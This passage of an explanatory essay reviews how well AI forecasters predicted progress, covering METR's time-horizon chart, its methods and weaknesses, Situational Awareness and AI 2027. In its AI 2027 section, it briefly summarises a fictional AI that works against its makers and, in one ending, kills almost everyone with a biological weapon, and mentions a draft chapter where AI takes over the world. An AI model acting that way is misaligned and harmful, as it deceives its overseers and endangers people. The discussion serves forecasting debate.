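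Gwern admitted that he had been highly sceptical of the hypothesis when he first took an interest in AI, and that even in 2020 he had thought the curve was starting to bend. He was right that developers could go much further, but he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to persuade many organisations to change course, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022), he described Google, DeepMind and Facebook building large models of their own. Looking two years ahead, he suggested that mathematics might be close to a sudden advance and predicted that the technology giants would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and its rivals rushed to follow. Like Kokotajlo, Gwern had predicted the technology more accurately than the behaviour of the people in charge of it, and he now calls the prediction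 about public access his most important wrong one.

Gwern's argument was well enough known that sceptics named him when they responded to it. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist attributed what he called "the enthusiast's argument" to Gwern and others, and predicted the opposite, that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 was not. He expected little to come of their abstract reasoning, but by 2026 AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics.

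### The forecasters who were too slow

Gwern and Kokotajlo stood out partly because experienced forecasters did so badly. In 2021 the Berkeley machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. One, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of its problems.

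The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022. It reached 50.3%, roughly what they had predicted for 2025. The result was announced on the last day of the forecast period, so their forecast would have looked far more accurate if the deadline had been one day earlier. On MMLU, a test of specialised knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the best system scored 67.5%. Progress was also a little faster than they expected on recognising actions in video, but slower on resisting images designed to fool a model.

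Small prizes and the website's limits on how much uncertainty forecasters could express explain only part of the error. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a team with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of the team's forecast. Lifland, who later became one of the community's most trusted forecasters, had also guessed far too low and called his prediction "quite poor". One LessWrong reader wrote that the results had probably made them more pessimistic about AI risk than anything else on the site that year, "perhaps for no particularly good reason".

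Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, shared the lesson with other researchers at a leading machine-learning conference. He also began making his own forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reported that the 2023 MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress. Metaculus forecasters did about as well. So at least the forecasters who were paying close attention could learn from a bad miss within a year.

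Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were slower to adjust. In a 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters weren't simply cautious about all new technology, since they had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

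In October 2026, Benjamin Todd published *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored how well superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype. He made most of the forecasts below after joining a forecasting panel that August.

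| Measure | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | On average well below Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Mostly 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
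| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion for those two by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI researchers had done somewhat better. He thought the heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though not by much. When they promised something within six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd traced his own errors to early 2025, when AI had recently begun to improve faster and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected a wider gap than there turned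 out to be between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

Many forecasters did well over a shorter period, so it is too sweeping to say that almost everyone underestimated progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were also about right on a test of AI research skills but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking.

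Scoring bold public promises gives the opposite result, that forecasters were too optimistic. Of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled by August, four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then. The site picks the "loudest" predictions and doesn't name its author, and five cases prove little. But anyone who wants to portray forecasters as too timid or too excitable can find examples.

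### Luck, detail and the unseen milestone

Even an honest record can mislead when many people make predictions. Suppose 200 people publish forecasts about AI and each has a 2% chance of looking right by luck. About four of them will look right, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will. Readers will remember only the forecasters who looked right.

Even when some forecasters are skilled, a reader can mistake luck for insight. If ten of the 200 have real insight, which gives each of them a 50% chance of looking right, about five of them will succeed, along with about four lucky forecasters. A reader who trusts one of the successful forecasters at random has a 57% chance of picking someone with insight, compared with 5% if she ignores the records. The records help her a great deal, but she still has a 43% chance of picking someone who was lucky.

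The detail in Kokotajlo's record is a good answer to this. A story with dozens of dated claims is harder to get right by luck than a vague forecast. If the forecasts in the example were so specific that a guesser succeeded only once in a thousand tries and someone with insight once in ten, her chance of having picked someone with insight would rise to 84%. Kokotajlo also had far fewer than 200 competitors. When he published the story, he knew of no other that was both as detailed and clearly more plausible. He challenged anyone who later mocked its errors to produce a more accurate story they had written in 2021, and promised to "bow deeply in respect" if they could.

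But Kokotajlo's correct predictions were not independent. Someone who assumed in 2021 that language models would keep improving with size could work out that companies would turn them into chatbots, the chatbots would make money and governments would start to fight over chips. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had just kept asking what the obvious next step was, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His 19 correct predictions are therefore more like a few good bets, and Gwern had already argued publicly for the largest one.

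Those forecasts were about products and methods, but the people who cite the record mostly want to know when AI will surpass human experts. Kokotajlo left his own estimate of that date out of the published story. In a later note under *What 2026 looks like*, he explained that his median estimate when he wrote the story was about 2029, and that AI took over the world in his unfinished chapter on 2027. He suspected that many readers with timelines of 20 years or more had found the story plausible without realising where it was heading.

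If he is right about those readers, the story's success is weaker evidence for short timelines than it seems. An observation favours one view over another only if the two views led people to expect different things. A reader who expected capable chatbots and assistants by 2026 and AGI in 2045 has no reason to change her mind when the chatbots and assistants arrive. Their arrival is evidence against the view of someone like nostalgebraist, who thought the technology would stall. Kokotajlo would reply that the long-timeline readers had missed the point. He challenged them to name an ability that AI would need to speed up its own development and that wasn't already emerging in his version of 2026. This is a serious argument, but his success in forecasting chatbots doesn't settle it.

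The 2022 tournament offers a rare direct test of whether accurate short-run forecasters share a particular view of the long run. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. This is only indirect evidence about AI timelines, since many of the questions had nothing to do with AI and the long-run ones were about risk, not dates. Still, if accurate forecasters had shared a distinctive view of the future, the results should have shown it.

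These records can also help correct for bias. If forecasters always underestimate the pace of progress, one can move their dates earlier. This worked for MATH in 2022, but the size and even the direction of the error change. Kokotajlo's next forecast, *AI 2027*, was too fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* might be the harder forecast, since it covered fewer years but more changes in the technology.

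Gwern described the underlying difficulty in the field where his own forecasts had succeeded. In the LessWrong discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, he pointed out that the smooth curves describe prediction error, which hardly anyone cares about, while scores on tasks jump around. He wrote that forecasters lacked a "take-over-the-world-ELO" (Elo is a rating system for chess players), a single number for dangerous ability that they could plot over time and extrapolate.

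## The chart of doubling task lengths as a shared reference point

In March 2025 METR published something close to the number Gwern had wanted, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR calls this number the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years.

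METR hoped the measure would explain why models beat experts on many tests, yet people found them only inconsistently useful in their daily work. According to METR, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, could do some tasks that take experts hours, but was reliable only on tasks that take them up to a few minutes.

### Timing people, then testing models

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

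Professionals with an average of about five years' experience then made timed attempts at most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable times for them.

Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so for each model the team fitted a falling S-shaped curve:

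p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. Under the formula, a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86 has an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour task. Real models had a similar spread, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

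The last step was to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the date each model came out:

log h = a + b × (release date)

The doubling time, log 2 divided by the slope b, was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The line ran from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to its o3 in April 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

People often misread the result. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group posts its scores, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded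 on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The revision of January 2026, and the ceiling

By the end of 2025 the best models were passing most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer.

| | Original task set | Revised task set |
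|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

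The revised tasks lowered the scores of old models and raised those of new ones, which made the recent trend steeper. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR had carried over the scores of models from before 2023 without rerunning them.

The new set was adequate for only a few months. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in the subtitle of *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI "might be obsolete soon". On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The set contained no task longer than 30 hours, so it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

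METR published its next measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

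So METR can again place the best models on the chart, at least for work whose results a computer can check. But the models did poorly on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Like a task that every model passes, a task that every model fails can't be used to rank them, but it does show that they have room to improve.

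### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They took this target from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued in 2023 that an AI that could outdo most knowledgeable people given a month for each task would be better than humans at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They also chose it because new employees often take about a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job the way a new employee does.

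Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A horizon of 167 hours is 31 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings away. At 131 days per doubling, the five doublings would end around September 2027, and at seven months each, around October 2028. METR's measured long-run figure of 196 days gives July 2028.

An error in the starting point has little effect on the projected date. In March 2026, METR's correction of a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would be a third of a doubling shorter, and the September 2027 date would move about six weeks later. If METR had overstated the horizon tenfold, the date would move 14 months later. An error in the doubling rate matters much more, because it accumulates with every doubling.

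When Kwa and colleagues did this calculation in 2025, their central date was mid-2029. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 gave a date of about 2027, but they had little confidence in a trend drawn through seven models. So far the faster trend has been more accurate. Starting from Opus 4.5 and doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached a 40-hour week in December 2026, and according to Faisal it had reached that length by November. Two more doublings at 3.6 months each would bring it to a working month around the middle of 2027.

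### Why the chart spread

Cotra's forecast was 169 pages long, and readers needed views on the brain, computer chips and the history of megaprojects to dispute it properly. METR's chart fits in a screenshot. It plots one number per model, with a line through them, and its vertical axis uses familiar units: seconds, minutes and hours. Toby Ord, who examined the data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), liked that human time provides a common measure for very different kinds of task, and thought the clear trend suggested METR was measuring something real.

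Each new model also gave people a reason to look at the chart again. METR published new scores on fifteen dates between March 2025 and May 2026. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* described days when the whole tech world seemed to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople have reposted the chart endlessly, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. It quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, calling the chart "many people’s first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The chart also reached officials. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for people who work on policy, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the evidence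 on AI's abilities and risks.

People also trusted the source. METR is a nonprofit that doesn't sell AI, and it publishes its analysis code and most of its results, though it keeps most of the tasks private so that companies can't train on them. Kwa and colleagues thank Cotra, Karnofsky and Lifland for comments on drafts, so several of the community's best-known forecasters, to whom others deferred about timelines, already knew the chart and its weaknesses when the paper came out.

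When two researchers shorten their timelines because of the same chart, their views converge without either copying the other. That makes the chart a better basis for agreement than gossip, but their forecasts will also share any errors in the chart. Many people who passed on a screenshot of it can't have checked how METR timed its tasks, so they were relying on METR and on the people who had vouched for it.

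### From a horizon to an AGI date

METR measures software tasks, and Kwa and colleagues specified that they were forecasting a one-month horizon on such tasks, not one-month AGI. Forecasters who want an AGI date have to add their own assumptions.

People who extrapolate from the chart have to decide how long a task horizon counts as full automation. A month may be too short, since people work on some research problems for years. Each tenfold increase in the required horizon adds a little over three doublings, or about 14 months if each doubling takes 131 days.

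They also have to decide whether the doublings will continue at the same pace. An AI that could do any task a human can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, as Kwa and colleagues note, and doublings at a steady pace would never reach it. Some forecasters therefore expect growth to be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first takes 131 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the first five take about 536 days, and the total never exceeds 1,310 days however many follow. The horizon would then grow without limit as June 2029 approaches.

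The table starts from Opus 4.5 in every case and changes only these assumptions.

| Horizon required | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every 131 days | 131 days at first, each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | October 2028 | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | November 2030 | December 2028 | January 2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | October 2032 | February 2030 | June 2028 |

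The dates span more than five years, even though all of them use the same score for the same model. Someone who already expects AGI in 2028 or 2032 can find a defensible row and column for that date. Someone who expects it in 2050 will struggle to find one, unless they think the trend will break or that success on these tasks is weak evidence of success at other work. The chart therefore narrowed the argument even among people who disagreed about the assumptions.

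METR has defended the plain exponential on the grounds that, for models released up to March 2025, it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also saw no sign of the slowdown an S-shaped curve would show. But Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act on their own, and eventually using AI to do AI research, would probably speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it down.

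Forecasters soon began checking their expectations against each new score. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, did so in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. The doubling time was instead about 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress had sped up somewhat, but without a very large jump.

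Readers used GPT-5's score in the same way against *AI 2027*, whose authors at the AI Futures Project have called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. After *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, another LessWrong user replied that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve required four hours by the end of the year. The gap did not close in time, and even Opus 4.6, the following February, had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. The chart also showed that some forecasts were too low, including Cotra's for the end of 2026. It let the community publicly check forecasts against a shared measure, which the 2020 arguments about worms and genomes never did.

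### Few long tasks, and fewer with a timed human

The chart's most obvious weakness is at the top, where the dates come from. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 set that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates.

In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared estimates of task length with measured times where it had both, and found that 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. Single timed attempts were only slightly better, with 80% falling within a factor of three. Such errors tend to inflate the top of the range, because the tasks that look longest are often ones whose length was overestimated. A statistical correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR warned against trusting the exact figure. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered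 the horizons of recent models by only 10–15%.

Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. On the two sets of harder tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR's averages leave out the failures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. One possible bias remained untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

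The choice of tasks makes a bigger difference, and METR considers it the main source of uncertainty. The January revision moved GPT-5's horizon up by 55% and one version of GPT-4's down by 57%. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours on the full set but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, almost entirely because it did so well on a handful of public machine-learning engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate.

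The estimated horizon also depends on the type of curve METR fits to the results. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine. Other reasonable curves that METR tried lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

The resulting error bars are wide. For Opus 4.5, the estimate is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. This range shifts the projected dates by only a few months. The low figure would delay a task horizon of one working month from September 2027 to January 2028, and the high one would bring it forward to April 2027. The uncertainty in the doubling time since 2023, which METR puts between 107 and 161 days, has about the same effect. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single horizon,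 because a set of tasks that is too easy raises the estimates for every model.

A subtler complaint is that equal steps on the chart's scale are not equally hard. The statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Yet progress sped up when the tasks should have become harder. Each doubling took about 174 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon, and about 113 days from there to Opus 4.5.

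Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has units of a constant size, as the Celsius scale does. If he is right, nobody can say whether AI itself is "improving exponentially". The objection is fair, but it weakens the extrapolation less, because a forecaster who asks when AI will manage month-long tasks is asking about a point on the same scale as the data.

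### Clean tasks and messy work

The more serious doubt is whether a month on METR's scale resembles a month of someone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results a program can check. Ord pointed out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, works best on such tasks. Developers may therefore have improved models fastest on the kind of work METR measures.

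METR explains on its web page that the people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer in the first hours of a contract. It has never claimed that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could automate an eight-hour working day. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. So an AI with an eight-hour horizon might do what someone who knows the code could do in half an hour to an hour and a half.

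Kwa and colleagues also checked whether progress was slower on messier work. They rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the AI is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons were very different. These results support the measured rate of improvement, but the 2025 study scored even its messy tasks automatically. When METR had people judge the work as a whole, the models did much worse.

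Tests from November 2026 confirm that the gap is large. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's performance on their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam took the extrapolated horizons from a conversion of Epoch's general index of AI ability, not from METR's measurements. His criticism therefore applies more to the people who extend the chart than to the chart itself, and he credits METR with trying to close the gap.

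A 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings. If horizons on real work grow as fast as METR's, doubling every 131 days, they will trail by about 22 months, and a forecaster can make the forecast date that much later. Naam thinks they are growing much more slowly. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far less between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the gap keeps widening, adding a fixed delay to METR's trend will not give the date when real research is automated.

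## Scenario documents: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Readers can use METR's chart to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, but it doesn't show which company might build it first or how a government might respond. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* described such events, and they spread short timelines to people who would never have read a paper on task lengths.

A scenario describes one possible future, including who does what, when and why. A forecaster might give a 20% chance that a foreign state steals a leading AI model by the end of 2027. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), Chinese spies steal an AI called Agent-2 in February 2027. A reader can picture the theft, describe it to a friend, and find out in March 2027 whether anything like it happened. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI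 2027*) that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read to the end.

### Counting powers of ten

The earlier document was *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and said this required only believing in straight lines on a graph.

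His unit was the order of magnitude, or OOM, which is a factor of ten. He expected the computing power used in training to grow by half an OOM a year and better algorithms to contribute another half. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, and two of them multiply to ten. So "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year:

effective compute = GPT-4's × 10^(0.5y + 0.5y)

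Here y is the number of years since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. By the end of 2027, effective compute would have grown by nearly five OOMs, or about 60,000-fold. The step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 was also five OOMs, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Aschenbrenner compared that step to a preschooler becoming a smart high-schooler, and expected another of the same size. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing handicaps, such as by turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools. His chapter on the calculation, *From GPT-4 to AGI* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), allows for three to six more OOMs by 2027 and treats a shortage of training data as a serious uncertainty.

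The growth rate has held up, since the 10.7-fold yearly growth in Crox's figures is almost exactly one order of magnitude. The comparison with schoolchildren is much weaker. Cotra spent most of her effort estimating how much computation would be enough, whereas Aschenbrenner assumed that equal steps in compute would bring equal steps in ability, and that the next step would produce a model as capable as an AI researcher. Even if effective compute grows exactly as he said, the last gains in ability may require more of it than the earlier ones did.

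Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essays a useful synthesis of "high-level Silicon Valley conversations". If that is right, readers who had already heard those conversations got an argument from Aschenbrenner but little new evidence. Other readers were hearing these ideas for the first time. That September, he discussed the essays with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at a Stanford Digital Economy Lab seminar.

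Because Aschenbrenner gave dates, others could check his predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated his main forecast as unresolved, since AI was good at coding but had not shown that it could carry out research from start to finish. It gave the same rating to his prediction that the US government would launch a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It put AI revenue well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched, although OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July. A commenter on *How did Leo do*, another evaluation, judged that he was wrong to expect open-source models to fade, because the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind.

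### Writing AI 2027

Lifland wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027* in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, whose 2021 story about 2026 had earned him a following. Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and wrote it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a volunteer, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

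AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. Its AIs automate coding in early 2027 and within about a year reach superintelligence, far outperforming the best humans at every cognitive task. Someone leaks evidence that the newest AI is working against its makers, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down and manage, with some luck, to build AI that stays on their side. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the team added the hopeful ending partly because a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were.

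The authors promoted the scenario hard. Their website has a panel of statistics that changes as the reader scrolls, and they offered bets to sceptics and bounties to critics. In his Astral Codex Ten post announcing the scenario, Alexander wrote that he didn't usually do podcasts. He had joined Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's hoping that his celebrity would make people listen to Kokotajlo, and he compared himself to a Hollywood actor in a discussion about famine.

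Few forecasts of any kind reach as large an audience as AI 2027 did. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, which the AI Futures Project wrote a few weeks after the launch, reports almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of the Patel interview. By then, Kokotajlo had appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and on Glenn Beck's show, and team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. A bar in San Francisco played a video meme about the scenario at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour". Kokotajlo testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. None of this shows how many people changed their minds.

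### The model beside the story

The AI 2027 team also published a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The team now uses a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder.

The simpler version of the model extended METR's trend, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes that took 4.5 months to double. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Lifland chose ten years. The model added a few months for the AI to become cheap and allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. It ran many times with different inputs to produce a range of dates.

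The forecasters gave about 45% weight to a faster-than-exponential trend, with each doubling 10% quicker than the last. Without the allowance for AI-assisted research, their central numbers give this formula:

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

Here t is the number of months since the start, and 45 is the first doubling time divided by 10%. The table compares the result with steady doubling.

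| Months from the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours, or about five working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The curves are hard to tell apart after a year, and after three years they differ by a factor of about 150.

The authors preferred a second version, called "benchmarks and gaps". It began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and added time for each difference between those tasks and a real job at an AI company. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the models might be wrong or leave something out.

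Lifland told AXRP that the team forecast timelines and takeoff (the speed-up from automated coding to superintelligence) fairly late, mainly to explain their reasoning, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. Many readers must have assumed instead that the story took its dates from the forecasting model. Kokotajlo had held a median of 2027 since 2022. Partly because of the model, he moved it to 2028 two months before publication, but the team kept the story's 2027 date.

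### A physicist reads the code

The most thorough criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist. Its main objection is to the faster-than-exponential curve, which becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. An AI with a starting horizon of one nanosecond would reach a superhuman coder's horizon before the end of 2029, even if that horizon were a trillion years. Another critic, Peter Johnson, reduced the starting horizon in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median moved only to 2035. The AI 2027 team replied that the curve was quick and dirty and never meant for such inputs, since the trend would not be faster than exponential at that level of ability. This is a fair point about nanoseconds, but the 10% figure strongly affected the forecast, and the model included no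 uncertainty about it.

No one could tell from the data which curve was right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted better than the one in *AI 2027*. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The write-up also differed from the program. It fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would match the best humans, but the program never used the result. The program instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the range the curve gave. Lifland replied that the curve had "informed" those dates. The scenario also included a graph of rising time horizons that did not come from the model. Alexander and Kokotajlo had each plotted a new AI's score on a version of that graph and cited the match as weak evidence for the forecast. Lifland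 checked the graph against real runs of the model and agreed that it was not representative.

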